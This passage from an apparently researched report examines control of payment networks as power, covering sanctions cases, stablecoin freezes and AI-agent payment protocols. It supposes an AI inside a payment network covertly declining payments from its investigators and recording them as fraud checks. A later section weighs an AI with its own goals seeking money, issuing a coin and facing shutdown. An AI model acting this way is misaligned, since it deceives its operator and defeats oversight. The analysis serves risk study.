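| Early March | Visa and Mastercard payments across its border | The two companies | All card payments inside Russia |
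| 12 March | SWIFT access for seven banks | The EU | SWIFT access for other banks, including one that handled gas payments |
| September | Mir payments at several large Turkish banks | The banks, after a US warning | Mir in a few other countries |

Most of the cards Russian banks had issued ran on Visa or Mastercard. After Visa left Russia, its Russian-issued cards could still be used to buy groceries in Moscow, because NSPK processed the payments, but they stopped working in Istanbul. Mir's share of card payments inside Russia rose from about a quarter in 2021 to more than half in 2023. By leaving, Visa gave up a market that had provided about 4 percent of its revenue.

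Russia found it much harder to replace payments abroad. The Turkish banks had wanted Russian tourists' business, but the US Treasury warned that helping Mir to expand could expose them to sanctions. In 2024 many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian companies' payments for similar reasons. Russian importers turned to intermediaries, who charged fees. So eight years of preparation protected payments within Russia, where the government could give banks orders, but not payments that depended on foreign banks.

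### The blockade of WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, began releasing American diplomatic cables in November 2010. The State Department sent it a letter calling its activities illegal. Within days, PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, and Visa, Mastercard, Bank of America and Western Union followed, all without a court order. In January 2011 the US Treasury said it did not have enough evidence to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list.

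WikiLeaks said that the blockade cost it 95 percent of its revenue, though it had reason to stress the damage. It started taking bitcoin in June 2011 and suspended publishing that October to raise money. It later found a French organization that could accept card donations for it. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor, Visa's partner there, to reopen card payments to WikiLeaks or pay 800,000 krónur a day, then about $6,800.

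The payment companies probably cared more about avoiding legal trouble and bad publicity than about the fees from a small customer. They seriously harmed WikiLeaks without a trial or even a formal order. WikiLeaks survived, partly because it needed only enough donations to run a website. A retailer that lost 95 percent of its revenue would probably have closed.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

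The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and other grave offenses. The United States objected to the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. In February 2025 President Trump signed a sanctions order that at first applied only to the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned more than a dozen people under the order.

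Newsday reports that Khan's bank accounts were among those closed, and that the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost immediately lost access to her credit cards. Another judge, Beti Hohler, told members of the European Parliament that this made it "sometimes impossible" to buy a plane ticket or subscribe to an online newspaper, according to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*. NOTUS's *ICC President Says Her Credit Cards Were Shut Off* gives a similar account from the court's president, Tomoko Akane. Courthouse News describes blocked transfers, closed accounts outside the United States, and effects on family members.

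A Dutch bank cancelled one judge's card, and the judge blamed "over-compliance", meaning that banks do more than the law requires (The Guardian, *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed*, 2026). Banks have a strong financial reason to do so. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for breaking American sanctions. Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from a judge's account. If keeping the account open adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a penalty that large, the expected cost is $8,900 a year, more than 40 times the income.

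On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Quell (2026) reports in *'Piece by piece'* that the measures cut the court off from American financial services, technology companies and the use of dollars. The Treasury issued a licence that gives people 180 days, until early April 2027, to continue the dealings needed to keep the court running. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports the State Department's explanation that the delay gives member countries time to show progress in resolving American concerns. The United States was therefore using the threat of refusing these services to put pressure on the court's 125 member states in bargaining, as well as to punish the court.

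The court said it would carry on with its work, but its members have had difficulty protecting its bank accounts. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called finding a solution "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). The EU has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) asked the EU to activate it at once, noting that the American order exposes companies outside the United States to sanctions too. If the EU did so, a bank might have to choose between breaking European law and losing access to dollars. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, considers the statute a last resort (EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*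 (2026)).

On 2 December Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026) warned that the International Criminal Court could soon be unable to use basic banking services, and called for it to have access to the European Central Bank. This might work better than the statute, because the United States could hardly cut off the euro's central bank without disrupting its own financial system, while a commercial bank has no such protection. Three judges are suing the US government over the sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

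### Frozen stablecoins

The issuer of a stablecoin can usually stop a user from spending it, even if the user keeps it in a private digital wallet. The program that records who owns each coin includes a list of blocked addresses. Once the issuer adds an address, the program rejects any transfer from it. Tether, a stablecoin issuer, can also destroy the frozen coins and issue new ones, for example to return money to the victim of a theft.

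Tether said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of USDT over links to crime, most of it since 2023. That equals about 2 percent of the USDT in circulation in September 2026. From 2023 to 2025, Tether froze about $3.3 billion at more than 7,000 addresses, while Circle froze about $109 million at 372, according to the analytics company AMLBot. Circle generally waits for a legal order, whereas Tether acts more readily on requests from the police.

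Tether has not always followed American sanctions. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto payments come from. Circle froze the listed addresses at once, but Tether waited for a request from law enforcement. In December 2023 Tether made it policy to freeze sanctioned wallets. It is based outside the United States, but it keeps most of its reserves in US government debt, which gives it good reason to cooperate. *Statecraft and Digital Currencies* (Alonso Trabanco, 2025) argues that states are turning corporate stablecoins into tools of foreign policy, and Tether's change of policy fits this argument.

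In March 2025 the stablecoin issuer Tether froze about $28 million belonging to Garantex, a Russian crypto exchange under American and European sanctions. The freeze led Garantex to suspend its services the same day. Many of its customers moved to a new exchange, Grinex, which promoted a stablecoin backed by roubles at a Russian state-owned bank. The freeze had given Garantex's customers a reason to adopt a coin that Tether could not freeze.

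### How strong the weapon is

These cases suggest that control of payments can do people serious harm but is less reliable at making them obey. Iran made the clearest concession, in 2015, but it was also under an oil embargo and many other sanctions. Russia kept fighting, and WikiLeaks resumed publishing. The court has not given in either, though the full sanctions on it have not yet taken effect.

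Payment control has worked much better on intermediary companies than on its final targets. SWIFT dropped Iranian banks in 2018 against the EU's wishes, Turkish banks gave up Russia's Mir card network, and European banks closed judges' accounts. In each case a threat was enough, because the company would have risked its whole business to keep a few customers. An operator that wanted to isolate someone might therefore need to control only one network that other companies could not do without.

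Threats probably have more effect than the known cases show. If a bank quietly turns away a customer whom Washington dislikes, or a charity drops a project that might upset its bank, there may be no dispute for anyone to report. But using this power gives its targets a reason to build alternatives. Russia built its own card system because of the 2014 sanctions, so Visa and Mastercard had much less power over Russians in 2022.

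### Whose power it was

Private operators were mostly exercising a state's power. Governments ordered or threatened the exclusions from SWIFT and the closing of judges' accounts, and Tether and Circle usually freeze coins to help the police or comply with sanctions.

Some payment companies went further than the law required. Visa and Mastercard left Russia entirely, although sanctions covered only certain banks. Ukraine's president had asked them to leave, and the US government approved. Payment companies cut off WikiLeaks after the State Department sent it a hostile letter, but the department had not ordered them to. Mastercard's rules for adult websites are the best example of a private operator acting on its own judgement, and they did not challenge any government.

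No private operator in these cases used payments to force a government to act against its wishes. This is only moderate evidence that a private operator couldn't. Visa would gain little by threatening a government and could lose a profitable business, so it may never have wanted to try. An AI company with political aims might take the risk, but a government would have strong ways to respond, starting with a court order like the one Valitor received.

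The claim that targets with state backing survive is weaker. Iran and Russia have armies and oil, and could have withstood a good deal without their payment systems. WikiLeaks survived without state backing, while the judges lost their cards despite support from the Netherlands and many other countries. It seems to matter more whether a friendly government has a payment network its opponent cannot reach and is willing to make banks use it. Russia had such a network for domestic payments, but Panama, which used the dollar, had none when the United States froze its money in 1988.

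### What AI could change

Card networks already use machine learning to check payments for fraud before a bank approves them. Banks compare customers' names with sanctions lists, and stablecoin issuers block particular addresses. These systems are fast, but they mostly look for a match or an unusual pattern, and do not work out what can be learned about a person from each payment. The uses of more capable AI described below are conjecture, since no operator is known to have used it in these ways.

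An operator could have an AI system study every payment. M-Pesa carries about 127 million transactions a day in Kenya. Reviewing each one for a minute would take about 265,000 people working eight-hour days. An AI system that could do it for a hundredth of a cent per payment would cost about $12,700 a day. The system could combine payments with phone records or public posts to guess who supported a protest or was about to leave a job.

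An AI system that monitors payments for links to a banned opposition group could flag far more innocent payments than real ones. Suppose that the network handles about 127 million payments a day, that one in 100,000 goes to the group, and that the system catches 99 percent of these while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of all other payments. Each day it would flag about 1,260 payments to the group and about 127,000 innocent ones, so only about 1 percent of the flagged payments would have gone to the group. An operator that cared about its customers would have to investigate further before acting, though one that wanted to frighten people away from the opposition might not mind the errors.

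AI could also make it cheap to set different terms for each user. Suppose three shops each take $1 million a year through a network, and would leave if the fee went above the rate shown:

| Fee | Shop A (leaves above 1%) | Shop B (leaves above 2%) | Shop C (leaves above 4%) | Operator's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 2% for everyone | Leaves | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
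| 4% for everyone | Leaves | Leaves | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| A separate fee for each | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |

By charging each shop a different fee, the operator keeps all three shops and earns 75 percent more than with the best single fee. It would charge the most to the shops with the fewest alternatives, which would make lock-in more profitable. The operator could also offer a newspaper a lower fee in exchange for friendlier coverage, or raise the fees of a company that lobbied against it.

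Declining some of a person's payments might be harder to notice than closing their account. Suppose a network normally declines 5 percent of payments, and its operator raises this to 10 percent for its critics. A critic who makes 30 purchases a month would see about three declined instead of one or two, which could easily be bad luck. But if 1,000 such critics pooled a month of records, they would find about 3,000 declined payments out of 30,000 instead of the expected 1,500, a difference too large to be chance. This kind of targeting is easiest to hide from people who cannot compare records, and an AI assistant working for users could help them compare.

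Greater precision could also make the use of payment control less harmful. A bank may cancel all of a judge's cards because checking each purchase costs too much. If checking were cheap, the bank could block only the payments that the law forbids. But the same precision would also make it cheaper to cut people off. Visa had to give up 4 percent of its revenue to leave Russia, while an operator that blocked 500 chosen people would lose almost nothing, and few other customers would have a reason to complain.

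An AI acting on its own inside a company's payment network could use these powers without its operator's knowledge. It might decline payments made by someone investigating it and record each refusal as a fraud check. It could not offer to restore service in exchange for obedience, as a government that announces sanctions can, without revealing itself. So it would be better able to hinder people than to give them orders, at least until it no longer needed to hide.

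## How AI agents pay today and who chooses the network

AI agents now make some purchases for people, so control over payments includes control over those purchases. An agent can pay with its user's ordinary card or send a stablecoin directly to a website. The two methods differ in which companies can block the payment and who chooses the network.

### A one-cent payment with x402

Suppose an agent is writing a report on shipping costs, and a website sells the latest figures for one cent a page. The agent's developer has put $20 of USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin, in a digital wallet that the agent can use. The agent can pay through x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, a study for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, and Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent payment systems, describe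 how it works:

1. The agent's software requests the page.
2. The website's server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", which web standards had long included but websites rarely used. The reply gives the price, the coin to pay in and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to transfer one cent to that address, and the software repeats its request with the signature attached.
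4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the blockchain's fee.
5. The server sends the page.

Circle issues the money in this example, and the payment settles when the blockchain records the transfer. No person approves it, but several parties could stop it. The developer can limit what the agent spends, the website can decline to sell, the facilitator can decline to submit the transfer, and Circle can block the wallet's address. The company that runs the blockchain could probably hold up the transfer too. Researchers have studied the Base blockchain most closely, and the Bitcoin news site TFTC points out in *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) that Coinbase runs it.

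Governments could add checks of their own. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026), by two researchers at Singapore's central bank and media regulator, describes a demonstration in which a blockchain program checks each payment against sanctions and source-of-funds rules before any money moves. When one payment was too large to pass, the system settled part of it and held the rest until the buyer supplied evidence.

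The buyer cannot dispute an x402 payment after it settles. *A402* (2026) points out that facilitators submit payments without checking that the seller has delivered anything, and proposes a way to link payment to delivery. An agent that loses a cent to a bad website can stop using that site, but few people would want to buy a plane ticket on these terms.

### A 50-dollar purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

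OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, buy things with a card the user already has. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the wallet began with adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

Suppose a user asks a Dot to buy a $50 pair of shoes online. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan, which creates a record of what the user allowed. The card network then supplies a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. When the shop charges the substitute number, the charge goes to the real card, but neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number.

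From there the payment follows the same route as a card purchase in a shop, so the customer's bank issues the money and the banks settle later. OpenAI issues no money and, for now, takes no share of the payment.

OpenAI could still stop its agents from buying at a particular shop. The shop can also block a purchase, sometimes by accident. Its firewall may mistake the agent for an attacker, or its fraud software may reject a purchase that the user approved. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) predicts that merchants will make most of the changes. OpenAI wants them to adopt Web Bot Auth, which lets a website check the signature on a bot's request.

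Users keep their card's usual protections, such as those against defective goods, but it is less clear who should pay when the agent makes a mistake. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent cases in which the customer and the shop both acted properly but "something happened in the middle".

| | One-cent page with x402 | $50 shoes with ChatGPT Wallet |
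|---|---|---|
| Who issues the money | Circle | The customer's bank |
| Who settles | A blockchain such as Base | The banks, through the card network |
| Who can refuse | Developer, website, facilitator, Circle, blockchain operator | User, OpenAI, shop, fraud software, acquiring bank, card network, issuing bank |
| Who chooses the network | The website and the developer | The user, by choosing a card |
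| If something goes wrong | The seller may offer a refund | The customer can dispute the charge |

### Other payment standards

Cards work for purchases like the shoes but not for the one-cent page. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) puts the minimum fee per card payment at about 30 cents. Zhang and colleagues add that card systems must authorize each payment separately, which is slow for an agent that makes hundreds of small payments.

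The law firm Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) lists four major standards that do different jobs: x402, AP2, ACP and MPP. According to Hodge, Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorized an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, connects AI assistants to shops. MPP, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, handles payments between machines.

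With MPP, an agent can authorize a spending limit once and then make many tiny payments without recording each one on a blockchain. The data company Dune reports that Visa contributed a version of MPP for cards, and that another company extended it to Lightning, a network for small bitcoin payments. An agent could therefore use MPP to switch between cards, stablecoins and bitcoin.

The owners of existing payment networks are helping to write these standards. In July 2026, a foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, took over the x402 standard. This makes it harder for any one AI company to control the standard, though a company could still control the software that uses it.

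### Counting agents' payments

The best-known evidence that agents have become serious customers comes from the analytics company Chainalysis. It counted about 1,500 x402 payments on Base by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). More than 87 percent were for less than 10 cents. The typical time between a wallet's first deposit and first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90 percent of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, which the company takes as a sign that developers are funding continuing work rather than experiments.

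But a simple script can make x402 payments too, and its owner can send money back and forth between wallets at almost no cost because the facilitator pays the blockchain's fees. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how common this was. They collected every USDC transfer on Base from September 2025 to June 2026 that used the kind of signed authorization x402 uses and came through one of 30 known facilitators, a total of 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. They then traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went.

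A company can put $1 in each of 1,000 wallets, have them all pay a website it owns, and return the $1,000 to the original account. The blockchain then shows 1,000 sales, although nobody outside the company has bought anything. Ling and colleagues classed 21 percent of the payments as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money stayed in a closed loop like this. Another 64 percent were between wallets that appeared to be linked, often because the same account had funded them. Some of these payments may be legitimate, since a company that manages wallets for many customers would produce a similar pattern.

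The remaining 15 percent went to recipients with no known link to the payer. By value, at most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million could be genuine trade, and the researchers traced only about $188,000 to services they could name. The facilitators' fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each, so anyone could inflate the count cheaply.

There were also far fewer sellers than listings in the main public catalogue of x402 services. Its 25,163 listings for Base led to only 811 payment addresses, and just 249 of those had ever earned at least $10.

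Hodge's study for TRM Labs found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Hodge removed payments from an address to itself, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million of likely commerce. Hodge then used two tests to estimate a range for the share that came from AI agents. The looser test counted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required that the pattern last for months, and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller.

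By these tests, agents paid between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Even the higher figure could be too low, because Hodge acknowledges that an agent that buys the same one-cent search a thousand times would fail both tests, since its payments never vary. The evidence that most x402 payments are not independent purchases is therefore stronger than any estimate of how many come from agents.

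Other totals differ mainly because researchers count different things. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume at about $15 million since May 2025, while OpenZeppelin cites a report by Keyrock that gives $73 million. The data company Bitquery counted $2.59 billion in August 2026 alone, but most of this passed through one program that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an x402 payment looks the same on a blockchain as any other USDC transfer with a signed authorization. A count that includes all such transfers can be many times too high.

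| Source of the count | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Base, to the third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million | Not given |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million |

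All of these sums are tiny beside card payments. Visa's networks carried $14.2 trillion in the year to September 2025, or about $27 million a minute. At that rate, TRM's total of $52.7 million would take about two minutes, and the most that Hodge attributes to agents would take about four seconds. The gap is smaller for the number of payments, since Visa would need almost seven hours to process 198.9 million. x402 is far from being a dominant means of payment, though it may be a good way to make very small payments.

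### Which money AI models choose

Hodge finds that 99.6 percent of the value of x402 payments was in USDC. Developers usually decide what to put in an agent's wallet, and websites decide what to accept, so this doesn't show that AI models prefer USDC.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes bitcoin, asked 36 models to choose for themselves. Its study, *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, gave each model 28 scenarios in which it acted as an independent economic agent, and repeated each scenario nine times with different settings. None of the prompts mentioned bitcoin or offered a list of answers. Of the 9,072 responses, 48 percent chose bitcoin and 33 percent stablecoins, but the answers depended on what the money was for:

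| Use | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Official currency and bank money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Setting prices | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% |
| Making payments | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% |
| Settling debts | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% |

The institute emphasizes that about nine in ten responses favored digital money over official currencies. But nearly all stablecoins are promises to pay dollars, and if they count as official currency, official currencies account for 58 percent of the answers about payments.

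How often the models chose bitcoin varied widely by developer, averaging 68 percent for Anthropic's models and 26 percent for OpenAI's. The institute also suggests that more capable models choose bitcoin more often, since the rate for Anthropic's models rose from 41 percent with Claude 3 Haiku to 91 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. But the institute found a rate of 77 percent for the newer Claude Opus 4.6.

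A model may favour bitcoin because of its properties or because the model's training text contains a lot of praise for it. *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (2026) tests these explanations by having nine models rank eight assets by how reliable they are as money, with a fixed list of properties for each. In one version, bitcoin keeps its properties but is renamed "Bitstone". A model that ranked Bitstone much lower than bitcoin would be responding to the name.

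Neither study gave the models real money or a budget, or tested them on websites that refused some coins. An agent told to buy a page priced in USDC will normally pay in USDC, even if it chose bitcoin in a hypothetical scenario. The difference between developers' models matters more for the question of power, because it suggests that training affects what a model recommends. A company could train its models to favour its own coin, and users who asked for neutral advice might not notice.

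### A currency tied to computing costs

In 86 of the institute's responses, models proposed setting prices in units of energy or computing, such as an hour of a chip's time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a currency along these lines in *ClawCoin*. They argue that an agent's main expense is the AI models it runs on, so a dollar balance buys an unpredictable amount of work.

ClawCoin's value follows an index of what AI companies charge to run a standard set of tasks. For each model, the index takes the median price across sellers, which limits the influence of any one seller. The system then averages these prices across models, smooths the result and limits how far it can move at each update. In a test with five sellers, one seller's 50 percent price rise moved a simple average by 11.8 percent but the median version by 1.9 percent.

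Anyone can buy a ClawCoin from a reserve of USDC, or sell it back, at a price equal to the index's current value divided by its starting value. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 coins for $1,000 and the cost of computing then rises by 20 percent. Each coin is worth $1.20, so the agent can still buy the same amount of computing. But the reserve owes $1,200 and has only $1,000 from this agent. To cover the difference, it needs extra money from the start or a good return on its assets, and the design delays redemptions when the reserve runs low. If computing instead became 50 percent cheaper, the 1,000 coins would be worth $500.

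Li and colleagues tested ClawCoin with simulated agents and with real ones whose prices the researchers controlled. In the simulation, price shocks cut the work an agent could afford by up to 24.7 percent if it held dollars and 1.9 percent if it held ClawCoin. This is close to what the coin's definition guarantees. When six kinds of agent worked together on tasks, they succeeded 92.7 percent of the time with ClawCoin, 81.5 percent with USDC, and 84.8 percent when they paid in USDC but each kept its own private index of computing costs.

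Part of this improvement probably comes from features unrelated to the unit of account. The ClawCoin version made all the payments for a task succeed or fail together and enforced the budget automatically, while the USDC versions did not. A program could do the same with USDC, and comparing ClawCoin with that version would be fairer.

ClawCoin would also leave much of the existing power over payments in place. Its reserve is in USDC, so Circle could freeze it, and the index starts from dollar prices. The people who choose which models the index includes would gain some power. The index leaves out models with too few sellers, so it might omit a leading model that only its developer sells. An AI company that issued a similar coin with an index of its own prices could change the value of holders' savings by changing its price list.

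### The power to set a default

AI companies may have more influence over how people pay than over which kinds of money exist. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. If OpenAI made one payment network ChatGPT's default, that network could gain more potential users in a day than most payment companies gain in decades. This could take it past the critical share at which people have reason to join without being paid.

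Users now approve each purchase and choose the card, so OpenAI has little room to influence which payment network they use. It would have more if users stopped reviewing purchases. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over to AI agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). A user who set a monthly limit of $300 might never check which network the agent used.

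The company might not need merchants to accept its coin. It could keep users' balances in the coin and convert what they spent to dollars at the moment of purchase, so that shops received ordinary card payments and didn't have to change their checkouts. But the coin would still not be a unit of account, and it would depend on the card networks that the company presumably wanted to replace.

Agent payments would have to grow a great deal before such a default gave anyone much power. If a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users each let an agent spend $100 a month, the total would be $144 billion a year, about 1 percent of what Visa's networks carry.

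OpenAI's experience also suggests that a large audience isn't enough. Its earlier Instant Checkout feature let people buy things inside ChatGPT but struggled, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Fortune notes that it worked only with select merchants. OpenAI cannot make shops sell to its users the way Brazil's central bank could make banks offer Pix.

### Agents with several wallets

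Agents could also weaken defaults, because users are less locked in when they can easily use several networks. A person may not bother to open a second account to save a few cents, but software can open one in seconds. A new network with lower fees could then win payments almost immediately at every merchant that accepted it.

Some services that use x402 already accept payment in more than one way, since the 25,411 services in its main catalogue offer 37,338 payment options in total. Yet nearly all the money is in USDC, and Ling and colleagues find that a single facilitator dominates on each of the two blockchains they studied. Easy switching has therefore not prevented concentration, but this is only weak evidence of lock-in, because payers may have had no better option to switch to.

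An agent that can use any network may also shift power to the company that runs the agent. Suppose a shop charges $100 by card or by stablecoin, and the user's card pays 2 percent cashback. An agent working only for the user would choose the card, unless the shop offered a discount of more than $2 for using the stablecoin. If the agent's provider earned $1 from each stablecoin payment, it would have a reason to make the agent use the stablecoin instead, and the user might never notice the lost $2 of cashback. Networks would then compete to pay the provider, much as Circle pays Coinbase to distribute USDC.

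So having several wallets available would protect users from a dominant network only if the agent chose among them in the users' interest or users could easily switch agents. Switching could be hard. A user who had spent a year setting limits, saving cards and building a purchase history with one assistant would have to start over with another, unless the two companies let them transfer this data.

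### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would be to change the default network for a random group of users and record how many of their payments stay on it when another network is cheaper. AI companies could easily run it, though they might not publish the results. Outsiders could give agents from several companies the same shopping list and several funded wallets, then check how often each agent chooses the cheapest way to pay.

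| What to measure | If defaults are powerful | If agents weaken lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Payments after a network raises its fee by half a percentage point | Most stay | Most move within days |
| Choices when the provider's own coin costs the user more | Agents often use it anyway | Agents rarely use it |
| Users who change assistants | Few, because they lose their settings | Many, with their wallets and limits |

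According to Constantin, United Airlines said on 11 November 2026 that it would block AI agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site. The bank JPMorgan and the broker Schwab also block agents. These companies can turn agents away because plenty of customers come to them directly. A small shop that got half its orders through ChatGPT could not, and might have to accept whatever payment method OpenAI chose.

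Some blocking is accidental and should disappear as firewalls and fraud software get better at recognizing agents. We can learn more about power from deliberate blocking. If United and Amazon kept agents out for years without losing much business, an AI company's default would have little influence over the largest merchants. If they gave in after customers moved to competitors that admitted agents, the AI company would have the kind of bargaining power that Visa has over shops today. United and Amazon might also admit agents only on their own terms, for example by requiring them to use the merchant's preferred payment method.

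## What an AI system could do as an issuer or operator in its own right

The agents that use x402 and ChatGPT Wallet spend other people's money as instructed. An AI system with goals of its own might want money for itself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that a system that can plan ahead will find power useful for almost any goal. It lists money as one source of power, along with computing, human labour, automated factories and social influence. Money can also buy some of each of the others. An AI might get money by stealing, investing, selling goods and services, or gaining influence over rich people and companies.

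Carlsmith stresses that seeking power is much easier than getting and keeping it. In one example, a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a bitcoin wallet and shuts the AI down. But a more capable system would better predict which attempts would fail, and would make fewer of them. If laboratories stopped seeing such attempts, their systems might have become safer or only more careful.

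### Holding money and issuing it

An AI can hold a currency that other people already accept, but to issue its own it needs people to accept its promise to redeem it. An AI with $1 million of USDC can spend all of it, unless Circle freezes the coins first. If it issues $1 million of its own dollar coin, it owes that amount to the holders and can keep only the interest on the reserves without putting redemptions at risk. At a 4 percent rate, that is at most $40,000 a year.

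Issuing is therefore a slow and very public way to raise money. An AI might hold a balance that few people knew about, but millions would have to know about a dominant coin, and journalists and regulators would ask who ran it. Bitcoin's creator stayed anonymous, but bitcoin carries no promise from an issuer, so its users didn't need to trust its creator. The main attraction of issuing would be control over other people's payments, such as the power to freeze their coins.

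### Barriers to an AI issuer

The first obstacle is that an AI is not a legal person. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that US law cannot hold an AI wallet responsible when something goes wrong. A promise to redeem a coin is a debt, so some person or company has to owe it. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that AI agents could help raise money or buy companies. But an agent probably could not start a limited liability company, because state rules require "human touches", Government Technology reports.

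Many countries also require issuers to have a licence, which an AI could not get in its own name. An unlicensed coin could still circulate on a blockchain, but banks and large exchanges would have good reason to avoid it.

Identity checks are a barrier to an AI holding dollars but not crypto-assets. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) notes that banks require government identification from customers, and card networks require registration and a tax number from businesses. Using a blockchain requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, which any program can generate. So an AI could hold bitcoin directly, but the dollars backing a dollar coin would have to be in somebody else's name.

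Whoever has the keys can spend the money, and people who control the computer that an AI runs on can usually copy or delete its keys. The AI also needs that computer to keep working, and large models need expensive hardware, mostly in data centres whose owners can close an account. Xu proposes markets in which agents rent computing power with cryptocurrency, but the sellers would still be people and companies subject to the law.

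### Why anyone would trust the promise

An issuer that controls its own reserves can keep its promise and earn a small income every year, or it can steal the reserves. Suppose each $100 of coins is backed by $100 of reserves, the supply of coins is not growing, and the issuer discounts future income at 4 percent a year. Income of $1 a year forever is then worth $25 today. The table also shows what that income is worth to an AI that expects a 30 percent chance of being shut down each year.

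| What the issuer keeps each year per $100 of coins | Value of staying honest | Value with a 30% yearly chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25, about what Circle earns | $6 | $0.50 |
| $3.30, about what Tether earns | $83 | $7 |
| $4.00, all the interest | $100 | $8 |

Taking the reserves is worth $100. Without growth, even an issuer that keeps all the interest gains nothing by being honest. If Tether's coins grew by 2 percent a year, its income from staying honest would be worth $165, but holders would have reason to leave as soon as they expected growth to stop.

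At companies like Circle, a separate bank holds the reserves, accountants examine them, and managers who stole them could go to prison, so customers don't have to rely on reputation alone. An AI without a legal identity would lack most of these assurances. The legal scholar Wulf Kaal has studied whether a record of good conduct could take their place. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), the risk of losing such a record can discourage misconduct under some conditions, and can make an agent better off accepting a temporary pause than resisting it. The prospect of an indefinite pause weakens that incentive and can reverse it. In the table, too, an AI that expects to be shut down has very little reason to protect its reputation.

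The AI could instead lock the reserves in an unchangeable blockchain program that pays anyone who returns a coin. People could then trust the coin without having to trust the AI. But the AI would give up the power to freeze coins or change the terms, which was the main reason to issue them.

### Truth Terminal

An AI chatbot has already helped make a token valuable. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist and researcher, gave a chatbot called Truth Terminal an account on the social network X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October an anonymous person created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, named after a joke religion that the chatbot often posted about. Truth Terminal promoted the token, and by November its market value had passed $1 billion. The price later fell by more than 90 percent.

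Truth Terminal's posts helped create demand for GOAT. But a person created the token, people traded it on a blockchain that the chatbot did not run, and Ayrey looked after the chatbot's wallet. Buyers mostly hoped to sell at a higher price, and shops did not set prices in GOAT. The case is therefore good evidence that an AI can draw attention to an asset, but it does not show much about whether people would keep their wages in an AI's money.

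### Proposals for agents that own assets

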